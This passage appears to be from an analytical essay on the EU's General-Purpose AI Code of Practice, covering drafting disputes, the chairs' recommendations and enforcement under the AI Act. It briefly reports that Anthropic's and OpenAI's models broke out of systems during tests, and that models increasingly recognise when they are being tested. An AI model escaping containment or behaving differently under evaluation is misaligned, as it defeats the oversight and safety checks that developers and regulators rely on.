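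ActuIA's *Code of Good Practices for General-Purpose AI* reports that by the third draft, civil society groups were accusing the Commission of giving in to large technology companies, while companies still found the text too restrictive. Companies could present their views directly to the chairs in workshops, which other groups could not do. To address this imbalance, the Commission took minutes and shared them with every participant. The minutes let others see what companies had argued, but gave them no way to ask follow-up questions.

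Removing the numerical targets probably helped the companies most. It also made failures harder to prove, since an official can more easily check whether a company met a 75% target than whether its effort was "appropriate". But some of the targets would have been easy to game. A company could have raised the share of hours it spent on testing by assigning inexperienced staff to the work.

Meta's complaint that the Code went beyond the Act was harder for the chairs to answer. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter goes far beyond what the industry was doing. That doesn't show that the chapter goes beyond the Act, because a company can be doing less than the law requires. The Act requires companies to reduce systemic risks but doesn't explain how, so almost any detail in the Code can look like either a fair interpretation or a new burden. One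 example is the Code's figure of 20 business days as enough time for most evaluations.

The chairs referred to difficult trade-offs and "challenging legal constraints", but they thought the chapter was the best framework of its kind in the world.

### After the authors left

On the day the Code came out, the chairs of the safety chapter published recommended next steps for the Commission. They wanted a review about every two years, with a way to make emergency changes. They asked for 100 people in the AI Office's safety unit and cited the UK AI Security Institute as a model for recruiting them. They also proposed a unit to follow developments at the frontier of AI, which they said was "nobody's job" because staff were so busy with urgent deadlines.

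The trawl panel's fishers had similar standing, since they could advise on the net but not decide. The Commission has not followed all of the chairs' advice. The chairs wrote the safety chapter assuming it would apply to between five and 15 companies, and warned that the Act's compute threshold might soon bring in far more models, but the threshold has not changed. The chapter does not seem to have been revised yet either, though a two-year review would not be due until the summer of 2027.

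This matters because parts of the text will become outdated quickly. The Code's test for a "similarly safe or safer model", for instance, depends on benchmark scores, and models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. The drafters anticipated this problem in general terms and told companies to allow for it. Somebody now has to decide how much allowance is enough, but the nine people who argued about the wording no longer have that job. The AI Office can issue guidance, so the exchange could continue if its staff know enough to discuss such questions with companies' engineers.

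European standards bodies could also replace the Code's language. In the early drafts, the chairs described the Code as a bridge to formal standards. If those standards use different terms, companies will have little reason to keep the Code's terms, which could die out as the wartime pidgins in Korea did.

### A voluntary code with fines behind it

The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the Commission had to wait a year to enforce them against new models. It has to wait two years for models already on the market, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC.

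The Commission may soon make its first serious use of its enforcement powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month. The plan followed the break-ins by both companies' models during tests. The Next Web noted in October that the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models.

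Both companies signed the Code, and several of its provisions directly concern these incidents. Signatories promise to send a first report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach. They also promise to isolate models from other systems to reduce the risk that a model copies itself to an outside system. Investigators could compare these promises with what the companies did.

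Some lawyers argue that the Act exempts research and so doesn't cover tests of unreleased models. If they are right, the Code can't cover those tests either, because its drafters had no power to extend the law. The best counterargument is that the Act requires companies to reduce systemic risks that may stem from a model's "development" as well as from its sale or use. Whether the Act applies could depend on whether the models were already on the European market when the incidents happened.

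The voluntary drafting zone ended in July 2025, so it did not itself become an enforced one. It was a fractionated zone under some pressure, since the Act would apply whether or not anybody helped to write the Code. It probably depended on interactional expertise among the chairs and officials (perhaps a 65% chance), though there is no public record of their private discussions. A relation between the AI Office and each company has replaced the drafting zone. Companies can reject the Code, as Meta did, but they must comply with the Act to keep selling their models in Europe.

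For now this relation is best classified as a boundary-object zone under pressure. Companies use the Code to organise their safety work and reduce their legal risk, and officials use it to decide what to ask for. Both groups understand its purpose. It would become an enforced zone if companies sent only what the law demands and officials learned only whether they had complied.

In a formal investigation, an engineer who could otherwise speak freely to the AI Office about a failed test may have to go through the company's lawyers, because the answer could lead to a fine. Respondents to the first draft had similarly warned that legal departments would want to approve research on risks before it began. An investigation could still produce exchange if the Commission used what it learned to write guidance on containing models during tests, and asked the companies' engineers to find mistakes in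 it.
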